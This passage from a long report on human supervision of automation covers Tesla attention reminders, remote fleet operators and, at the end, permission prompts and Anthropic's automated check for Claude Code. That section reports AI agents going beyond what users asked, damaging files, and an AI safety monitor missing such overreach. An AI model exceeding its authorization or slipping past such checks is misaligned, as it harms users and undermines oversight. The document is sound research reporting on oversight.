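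The last stages are for drivers who ignore alerts on purpose. A slowing car is harder to ignore than a noise, and a lockout takes away the convenience that tempted the driver to look away. Tesla used more stages than any of the other six manufacturers Cabrall and colleagues compared. Volvo's system gave a single warning and Infiniti's gave none.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their hands and eyes. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles (about 19,600 kilometres) on Autopilot, or one every five kilometres. Drivers responded to 98%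 of them during the first stage, which was purely visual.

| Reminders per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned how long they could wait. They triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate, and by the fourth week they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-stage reminders, they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than in the first week.

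The reminders took attention from the road. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and mirrors before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% during it, because they looked at the central screen where the message appeared. In 52% of the cases in which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel when the reminder began. About half of these reminders were therefore false alarms under Tesla's rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. The car measured turning force, which a resting hand may not produce.

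Drivers could also satisfy the sensor without supervising. Most nudged the wheel, some of them with a knee, and others turned a scroll wheel that also controlled the screen. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if people are trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". IIHS presents this as a lesson in how people learn in its summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

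Four drivers caused 16 lockouts, nine in the first week and one in the last. Mueller and colleagues see this drop as evidence that lockouts deter misuse. The evidence is thin because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, and everyone was getting used to a new car at the same time. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, so some may not have understood the penalty.

### The Tesla recall

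The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes involving emergency responders. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises what it found in 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little information. The other 467 fell into three groups:

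- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road after losing its grip, often on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

In the last group, cruise control kept the car moving after the automated steering had stopped, and drivers seem not to have noticed the change. Pilots miss mode changes in the same way.

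The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data. It also reports that the driver did not brake, or braked only in the last second, in 82% of the 135 crashes with records of drivers' reactions. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention.

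That last finding suggests that the main fault was in what the car measured. A louder reminder does not help when the sensor has already classed the driver as attentive. This also explains how Tesla could have the most stages of warning while NHTSA judged its monitoring weak for a system that did so much of the driving. NHTSA also criticized Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switching its own steering off if they persisted, which discouraged them from taking part in the driving. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers did not need to take part.

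In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of those it had on US roads, for a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists the changes, some of which depended on the car's hardware:

- more prominent visual alerts
- simpler ways to switch automatic steering on and off
- extra checks when drivers switch it on, use it away from motorways or approach traffic lights and signs
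- suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to stay attentive.

The recall was therefore a test of several measures at once, and only the first simply made alerts stronger.

Within months, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, after identifying 20 crashes of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA covered the cabin camera in tests and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

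The 20 crashes do not show whether the update worked. They occurred over a little more than four months, or about five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. But NHTSA may not have found all the later crashes by the time it opened the inquiry, and neither figure accounts for how far people drove on Autopilot.

Tesla had installed the remedy in almost 99% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked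 whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but they don't show how often this happens.

NHTSA is also examining Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. In March 2026 the agency stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars. Electrek describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and a concern that the system fails to warn drivers when glare or fog keeps its cameras from seeing the road. Stronger attention reminders would not address this concern, because they don't tell drivers when they need to intervene.

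### Better alerts or a different job

Mueller and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards can make drivers behave more safely. Escalated reminders became less common within weeks, and drivers whose hands were off the wheel put one back in 2.6 seconds on average. The researchers suggest reminders that start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to each driver's record would leave less time for other activities, though nobody had yet tested this. The Twente lighting is another example of how a better signal can make people notice more.

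Other researchers think that alerts cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that people are bad at watching a process that almost never goes wrong. The most direct remedy Cabrall and colleagues list is to skip Level 2, the partial automation that drivers must supervise. Fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended avoiding the monitoring role, but they had searched for research on keeping supervisors engaged, and such studies are unlikely to recommend abolishing the role.

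IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that Volvo drivers' chance of seeming disengaged more than doubled over a month of using Pilot Assist. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later study of 29 drivers, found that two of the three groups became more distracted or more inclined to drive hands-free over a month, and the third was highly distracted throughout.

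Watching drivers' eyes instead of their hands has not solved the problem. Ford's BlueCruise lets people drive hands-free as long as they watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and CNN (2026) reports that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. One driver was drunk and, according to NTSB investigators, driving about 27 mph (43 km/h) over the limit, so better monitoring might not have prevented that crash.

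Takeover requests cannot fully make up for inattention, even if the car detects every hazard. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, which van den Beukel and colleagues review, drivers who had not been watching the road could avoid a stationary object with five to seven seconds' warning. In 50 of the 109 Tesla crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. Even a request issued as soon as the hazard became visible would have come too late for many of those drivers unless they were already watching.

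The best-supported finding is that reminders teach people to do whatever the sensor measures. No one has tested a reminder that reliably tracks attention to the road, so the evidence does not rule out effective monitoring. Manufacturers could test one by sending different reminder rules to randomly chosen cars. They would need to measure how drivers respond to unexpected hazards, because a quick response to a reminder may only show that the driver has learned to silence it.

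A manufacturer can reduce how much people have to supervise the system by limiting it to roads and conditions it handles well. The manufacturer can also try to eliminate the need for a supervising driver, although companies that run driverless cars still need someone to help when a car gets stuck.

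## Alerts for one operator watching several robots, drones or vehicles

Unlike a driver answering a takeover request, someone who supervises a fleet has to leave the other machines unwatched while helping one, and alerts from all of them compete for the same attention. According to the review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, some commercial plans have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles.

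Some operators watch all their machines continuously and decide which one needs help. Others wait for a machine to send a request. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, relies on requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. When a car's software cannot choose an action with confidence, it sends a request, and an available staff member replies with advice that the software can reject. Staff do not have to watch cars that are driving well but, as with a takeover request, this approach depends on the software detecting the problem.

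### When two machines call at once

Suppose two delivery robots stop and call for help at the same moment. Robot A needs 65 seconds of the operator's time and robot B needs 15, including the time it takes to understand each situation.

| | A stands still for | B stands still for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator helps A first | 65 s | 80 s | 145 s |
| Operator helps B first | 80 s | 15 s | 95 s |

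Helping robot B first saves 50 seconds overall, but if robot A is blocking a tram line, the operator should start with A. To choose well, the operator needs to know roughly how long each job will take and what will happen to the robot that waits, and two identical buzzers don't provide that information.

Calls overlap much more often as the fleet grows. Suppose each robot runs for ten minutes on average between calls, each call takes 40 seconds to handle, and the calls are independent. While the operator is helping one robot, the chance that another will call is 6% in a fleet of two and 45% in a fleet of ten.

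Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, describe the fan-out model, which Olsen and Wood developed to estimate how many robots one person can manage:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention, and interaction time is how long it takes to help one. In the example, these are 600 and 40, so one operator could handle (600 + 40) / 40, or 16 robots. This assumes that no robot ever needs help while the operator is busy with another. Cummings and colleagues added the time robots spend waiting in a queue and waiting for the operator to regain situation awareness and act. Their estimates of how many vehicles a person could manage fell by 36% to 67%. A similar reduction would leave 5 to 10 robots in the example.

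### A fleet that calls all at once

Calls for help can arrive together when one event affects every machine. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and the disruption delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

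If 1,500 cars had sent requests at the same moment to 70 people who needed 30 seconds per request, the last answer would have come after about 11 minutes. A confirmation that delays one car by a few seconds can therefore block streets when a whole fleet needs it at once.

Many of the requests may not have needed an answer. Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, were among seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before anyone responds. Holding each request back for a few seconds might remove many of them, but the cars that did need a person would wait longer. Aurora said it designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if nobody answers.

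Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they need fewer confirmations, and set up a system for handling the most important problems first. Ranking them can be difficult. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. A queue that treats each car separately would not show this.

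Outsiders cannot tell how many requests for help operators normally receive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Most of what researchers know about alerts from fleets therefore comes from simulations.

### Telling the operator that no action is needed

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people played remote operators who continuously watched video from three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. They had to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to someone else, who would in theory take over.

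Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped, a short message giving the reason, and a coloured border. Ten seconds after a vehicle stopped, its border usually turned from green to amber. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

Near the end of each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one stop. Without it, people intervened significantly more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The alert therefore prevented some necessary interventions as well as unnecessary ones. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help without the alert.

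The timer stayed on throughout the experiment, so its effect was not tested. Participants said it was valuable, but they were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). A running timer may have reassured them during short stops and worried them during long ones.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel uneasy about an unfinished event and prefer doing something to waiting, and that the alert eased this pressure by showing that the vehicle had registered the stop. A simpler explanation is that participants were used to seeing the border change after ten seconds, so they had good reason to suspect a fault when it stayed green (the colour for a moving vehicle) while the timer showed that the vehicle had stopped. Testing a group that never saw amber alerts would help separate the two explanations.

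The text messages influenced people more than the border did. People intervened 92% of the time when a message asked for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the display did not show their progress. One participant explained that a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without an update. A message such as "passenger boarding, door still open" would have removed this doubt.

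The absence of such a notice is also informative. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 long stops need an operator. The vehicles send a "no action needed" notice in 85 of the 90 harmless stops and, by mistake, in one of the 10 that need help. That leaves the operator 14 stops without a notice to check. Nine of them need help, compared with only one of the 86 stops with a notice.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is working as expected and send nothing when it is unsure. Silence then gives the operator a reason to check the vehicle, whereas officers on the Royal Majesty had reason to take silence as a sign that all was well. A broken data link would also attract attention, because it would stop the confirmations. But the confirmation gives no protection when the software is confident and wrong.

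The notices also need to be quiet. Bogg and Birrell's university, Coventry, reports that operators found clear, timely messages helpful but too many of them distracting. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), their main account of the experiment, reports that people monitored best with five to seven vehicles. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for unnecessary interventions, so reassurance may be most useful to operators who have little to do.

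### Watching the alerts instead of the robots

Bahodi and colleagues tested explicit alerts with 22 people, mostly students, who supervised three or six simulated robots following set routes on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its route. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either stopped or corrected itself. In half of the trials, an orange warning appeared in a list of robots beside the map. Each person spent two and a half minutes on each of the four combinations. The results exclude one person, who preferred to watch without intervening.

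With six robots, the warnings reduced the median number of complete stops from two to zero, and people steered drifting robots back about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people steered them back about one second sooner, and the warnings made no significant difference to the number of stops. People made about the same number of manual corrections in every condition, so the warnings seem to have made them intervene sooner but not more often.

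When people supervised six robots without warnings, a median of 18% of the recoveries happened without their help, compared with a median of 0% in the other conditions. This was probably because they noticed the drifting robots later. However, two participants said they were more willing to let the robots correct themselves when there were many. About 81% of participants said they generally tried to steer the robots back without waiting.

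The warnings also seem to have changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that when warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One described dealing with a warning, returning to the list to find another robot off course, and losing sight of the rest. Six people still preferred the map. These accounts come from interviews, and Bahodi and colleagues did not track participants' eyes or test their situation awareness. They suggest putting warnings on the map, so that people see the alert and the robot's surroundings together.

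The experiment probably understates how hard a larger fleet is to supervise, because Bahodi and colleagues kept the total number of faults the same. People with six robots had to watch more robots without having more faults to handle. Each robot also failed half as often, which may be why participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six.

Eye tracking can show where people look but not why. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's gaze while they watched videos of two robots working. They then replayed some of the moments when each person had looked from one view to another and asked what had caused the shift. Some patterns were common to several people, but others varied. A robot's movements can act as an unintended alert, and Zhou and colleagues hope designers will adjust these movements to suit each operator. A robot doing routine work could then avoid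 movements that draw the operator's attention away from a robot doing something risky.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Operators of some fleets have too little to do. One pilot of Predator military drones described 90% of the job as sheer boredom. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether sounds could bring an operator's attention back at intervals. In an earlier study, the second-best performer was distracted about 45% of the time but kept returning to the task, and did about as well as the best performer, who was distracted 10% of the time.

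Nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. The necessary work took 2.1% of the time, or about five minutes per session. Students could read, eat, talk to each other or use a laptop. In one session, their headphones played doorbell-like chimes at a rate that rose and fell on a preset schedule.

The chimes had no significant effect on performance, workload or how students divided their attention, though average performance was slightly worse with them. The students needed little prompting, since they gave the task their full attention 64% of the time and were completely distracted only 12% of the time. Some were confused when they heard a chime while already paying attention. The chimes sounded regardless of what the student was doing, unlike attention reminders in cars.

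The suggestion that the chimes help distracted operators is based on one student. He was distracted 31% of the time in the session with chimes, more than anyone else, and his attention rose and fell with them. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was higher in the session without chimes, which was his second, when he had more practice. Even if the chimes had no effect, testing nine people at the usual threshold would give a 37% chance of at least one significant correlation between chimes and attention.

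Mkrtchyan and colleagues proposed a new experiment with people who find it hard to sustain attention. They also suggested basing the alerts on the mission or on how the operator was using the system, so that the alerts could avoid interrupting an operator who was already working.

### What drone pilots ask for

Most of these experiments used students or people playing a role. *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling* (Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced drone pilots, but examined their preferences, not their performance. In a survey, 55 pilots described 154 critical situations, of which 56 involved collisions, 36 pilot error and 24 loss of signal. Only six of the pilots had ever flown several drones at once.

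Eight pilots designed alerts for a control room, using a paper picture of a screen with nine camera views and a map. Each pilot considered four dangers: a tree, a bird, a failing battery and a drone drifting out of range. All 32 designs combined sight and sound, and 22 added vibration. The pilots often chose a coloured frame or icon with a beep, followed by a spoken message. They all wanted the signals to get stronger as the danger increased, and one wanted vibration to start if the operator had not responded after about ten seconds.

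The pilots had coloured pens, recorded sounds and a vibrating watch in front of them, which may have encouraged them to use all three senses. They also dealt with only one drone in trouble at a time. If two drones sent alerts at once, their beeps and vibrations could be hard to tell apart and their spoken messages could overlap. Coloured frames would still show which drones were in trouble, so a designer could give each of them a frame but let only the most urgent one make a sound.

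Performance results are less consistent. Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, tested people who supervised a simulated crop sprayer while searching the internet on another screen. In quiet conditions, they responded sooner to a visual warning with vibration than to one with sound, but tractor noise removed the difference. In another test, people without farming experience responded sooner when the visual warning came with sound. Among warnings that used a single sense, visual ones worked best and vibration worst. These results support using a visual signal, but they do not support a fixed rule about what to add to it. Because participants supervised only one machine, the results also do not show which combination works best when several machines send alerts at once.

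### Catching up with the rest of the fleet

Helping one machine interrupts an operator's monitoring of the others. Afterwards, the operator has to get past the usual resumption lag and find out what the other machines have been doing. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues tested two replay tools with nine students who supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. The students had to leave six times, for about two minutes each time, to do a task in the next room.

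One group had only the ordinary displays, which included a log of messages. A second group also had a timeline with a row for each drone, where icons called bookmarks marked important events. Clicking a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. The third group had the bookmarks and could also replay any period at about ten times normal speed.

The history could change what a student should do. In one case, a danger area had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the better detour was to the north. The current map showed where the area was, but the student needed its earlier positions to see which way it was moving.

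Students with either tool detected 90% of the events that happened while they were away, compared with 75% for those without one. Their recovery times did not differ significantly. Scott and colleagues also report that the tools significantly improved simple decisions, but the p-value of 0.102 was just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The experiment split nine students into three groups, so it could have missed any effect that was not very large.

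When decisions were complex, students tended to recover faster with bookmarks alone than with the animated replay, probably because they could jump straight to an event. The replay tool in St. John and colleagues' study had also slowed people down. When decisions were simple, checking the timeline tended to take longer than working without it.

Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied mainly on bookmarks for targets and danger areas, and used bookmarks for routine changes in a drone's status only when the researchers asked them to list what had happened. Scott and colleagues recommend marking only events that matter to the mission, and suggest showing them as traces on the live map so that the operator could catch up on one drone without looking away from the others.

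## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent waits for its user's permission, and the danger is that the user may give it too readily. This differs from supervising drones and robots, where operators have to respond before something goes wrong.

A coding agent is software that does programming work from instructions in ordinary language. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed commands that can do anything from testing a program to erasing a database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

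Before an agent takes an action that could have consequences, it can show the user a permission prompt with the command it would run. The prompt is a kind of pop-up warning, but it halts the agent's work. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Checking the finished code does not replace checking the commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

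### How people learn to ignore a warning

Habituation was a familiar problem in computer security long before coding agents. According to the theory most researchers use, the brain forms a model of a signal when it first appears and automatically compares later signals with that model. If they match, the response weakens. The response partly recovers after a rest, and a signal that looks different can restore it.

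*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, used brain scans to show that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest gained a symbol or a red background, jiggled, or zoomed in.

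Attention, measured by brain activity and eye movements, fell as warnings were repeated. It recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. People habituated more slowly to warnings that changed.

Less attention does not always lead to worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked 102 students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday, and to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students saw about five permission warnings a day.

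| Risky apps rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students had good reason to keep reading them. Even so, those who saw the unchanging warning were installing nearly half of the risky apps by the end.

Another remedy is to make people interact with a warning before they can answer it. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogue boxes that drew attention to their most important line. In one experiment, people clicked "yes" on as many boxes as they could until the text changed and told them to click "no". Only 14% noticed the change at once, according to Vance and colleagues' summary. Colour and contrast did not help people who had already seen many boxes. People were significantly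 more likely to notice the change when they had to move the mouse across the line or type something before answering.

Habituation to one message can also spread to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman, with a routine notice about their score after each one. A single security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. People who had dismissed 14 notices paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, especially if it looked like the notices. The researchers tested whether fatigue explained the effect by showing some people a yellow duck instead of a warning, and concluded that it did not. Coding agents show dangerous and harmless commands in much the same box, and this experiment suggests the two should look different.

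Warnings can still work. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data from more than 25 million browser warnings seen by ordinary users in 2013. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure, they continued past a third of the warnings in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying the Chrome figure could mean either that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was annoying them with invalid ones.

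### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval rates for coding agents are also ambiguous, since users may approve a prompt by reflex or because the command is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed for whole tasks. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex, but accepted that most of the commands were probably safe.

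A high approval rate alone is very weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous (an invented figure). Someone who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.5%, and someone who never reads anything will approve 100%. Claude Code's users approve a smaller share than either, and many of their rejections may have nothing to do with danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

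Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had switched to a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of working faster.

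Switching prompts off removes the protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because people don't report the times when nothing goes wrong.

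### Plans and commands

Users may reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands because a plan covers many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of steps and the steps were independent, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, even if they checked each step no more closely than a command. Users may also scrutinise plans more closely, but the difference in rejection rates does not prove it.

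People also reject plans and commands for different reasons. They may reject a plan because they want a better one before the agent starts work, and this may have more to do with taste than with safety. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts abstract plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things an agent can show, and a raw one-line command among the least.

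Fewer prompts might still make people more careful. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same dangerous step, in a plan for some people and in a command prompt for others, and varying how many prompts they had already seen.

### One dangerous command

An approval rate cannot show how many dangerous commands people let through, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their responses to permission prompts.

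Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of its original text, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many only one of them caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

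| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

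Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits the research on habituation. But unless the timing of the dangerous command was random, testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by approving things faster.

Repetition during the session can explain only a small part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. If all 1,053 had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Others may have read the command without recognising the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

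### Would people protect their own projects better?

The testers had no files of their own to lose. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested how much this matters in an online experiment with 1,236 people, based on Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' repeated dialogue boxes. Participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a box, but lost all of it if they clicked through one they should have heeded. Having money at stake significantly reduced mistakes, and larger bonuses reduced them more. Programmers working on their own projects might therefore catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

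Of the 107 programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, which are often the most important.

Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so care with code does not seem to carry over to commands. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled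 for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. All these answers are self-reported, and people may judge "close review" by different standards. The answers still make it unlikely that the testers missed so much only because they were working on someone else's project.

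People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or reject each of its 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of these.

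These people had nothing of their own at stake either. But they saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and more than a third were for something the user had not asked for. A programmer may see hundreds of technical commands, almost none of them dangerous. Many of Yan's overreaching actions were also things a user might welcome, so approving one was not always a lapse of attention. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but they suggest that people catch more with some kinds of prompt than Anthropic's testers did.

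### The company that ran the test

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check standard in its own product. An outside vendor recorded the responses, which helps, but the dangerous commands may have resembled the ones Anthropic designed the check to catch. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and many real mistakes are less obvious. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent might delete shared copies as well as local ones.

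Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in three products, including Claude Code. The checks approved 54% to 93% of actions that went too far when users had not stated their limits, and far fewer when they had.

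The comparison with the testers also covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure false alarms. A check that blocked everything would have caught every one of those commands. But in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged.

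In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the automated check was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. At that rate, if misses were independent, there would be about an even chance that the check missed at least one of six dangerous commands.

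The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the result for obvious dangers and people who respond to prompts as they usually do. The study did not compare the automated check with a programmer who reads every command carefully. Anthropic had written that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for such a programmer.

### From asking every time to asking about risk

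Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is a form of mediated interruption. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. The check reviews most other actions, including shell commands. If it blocks one, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

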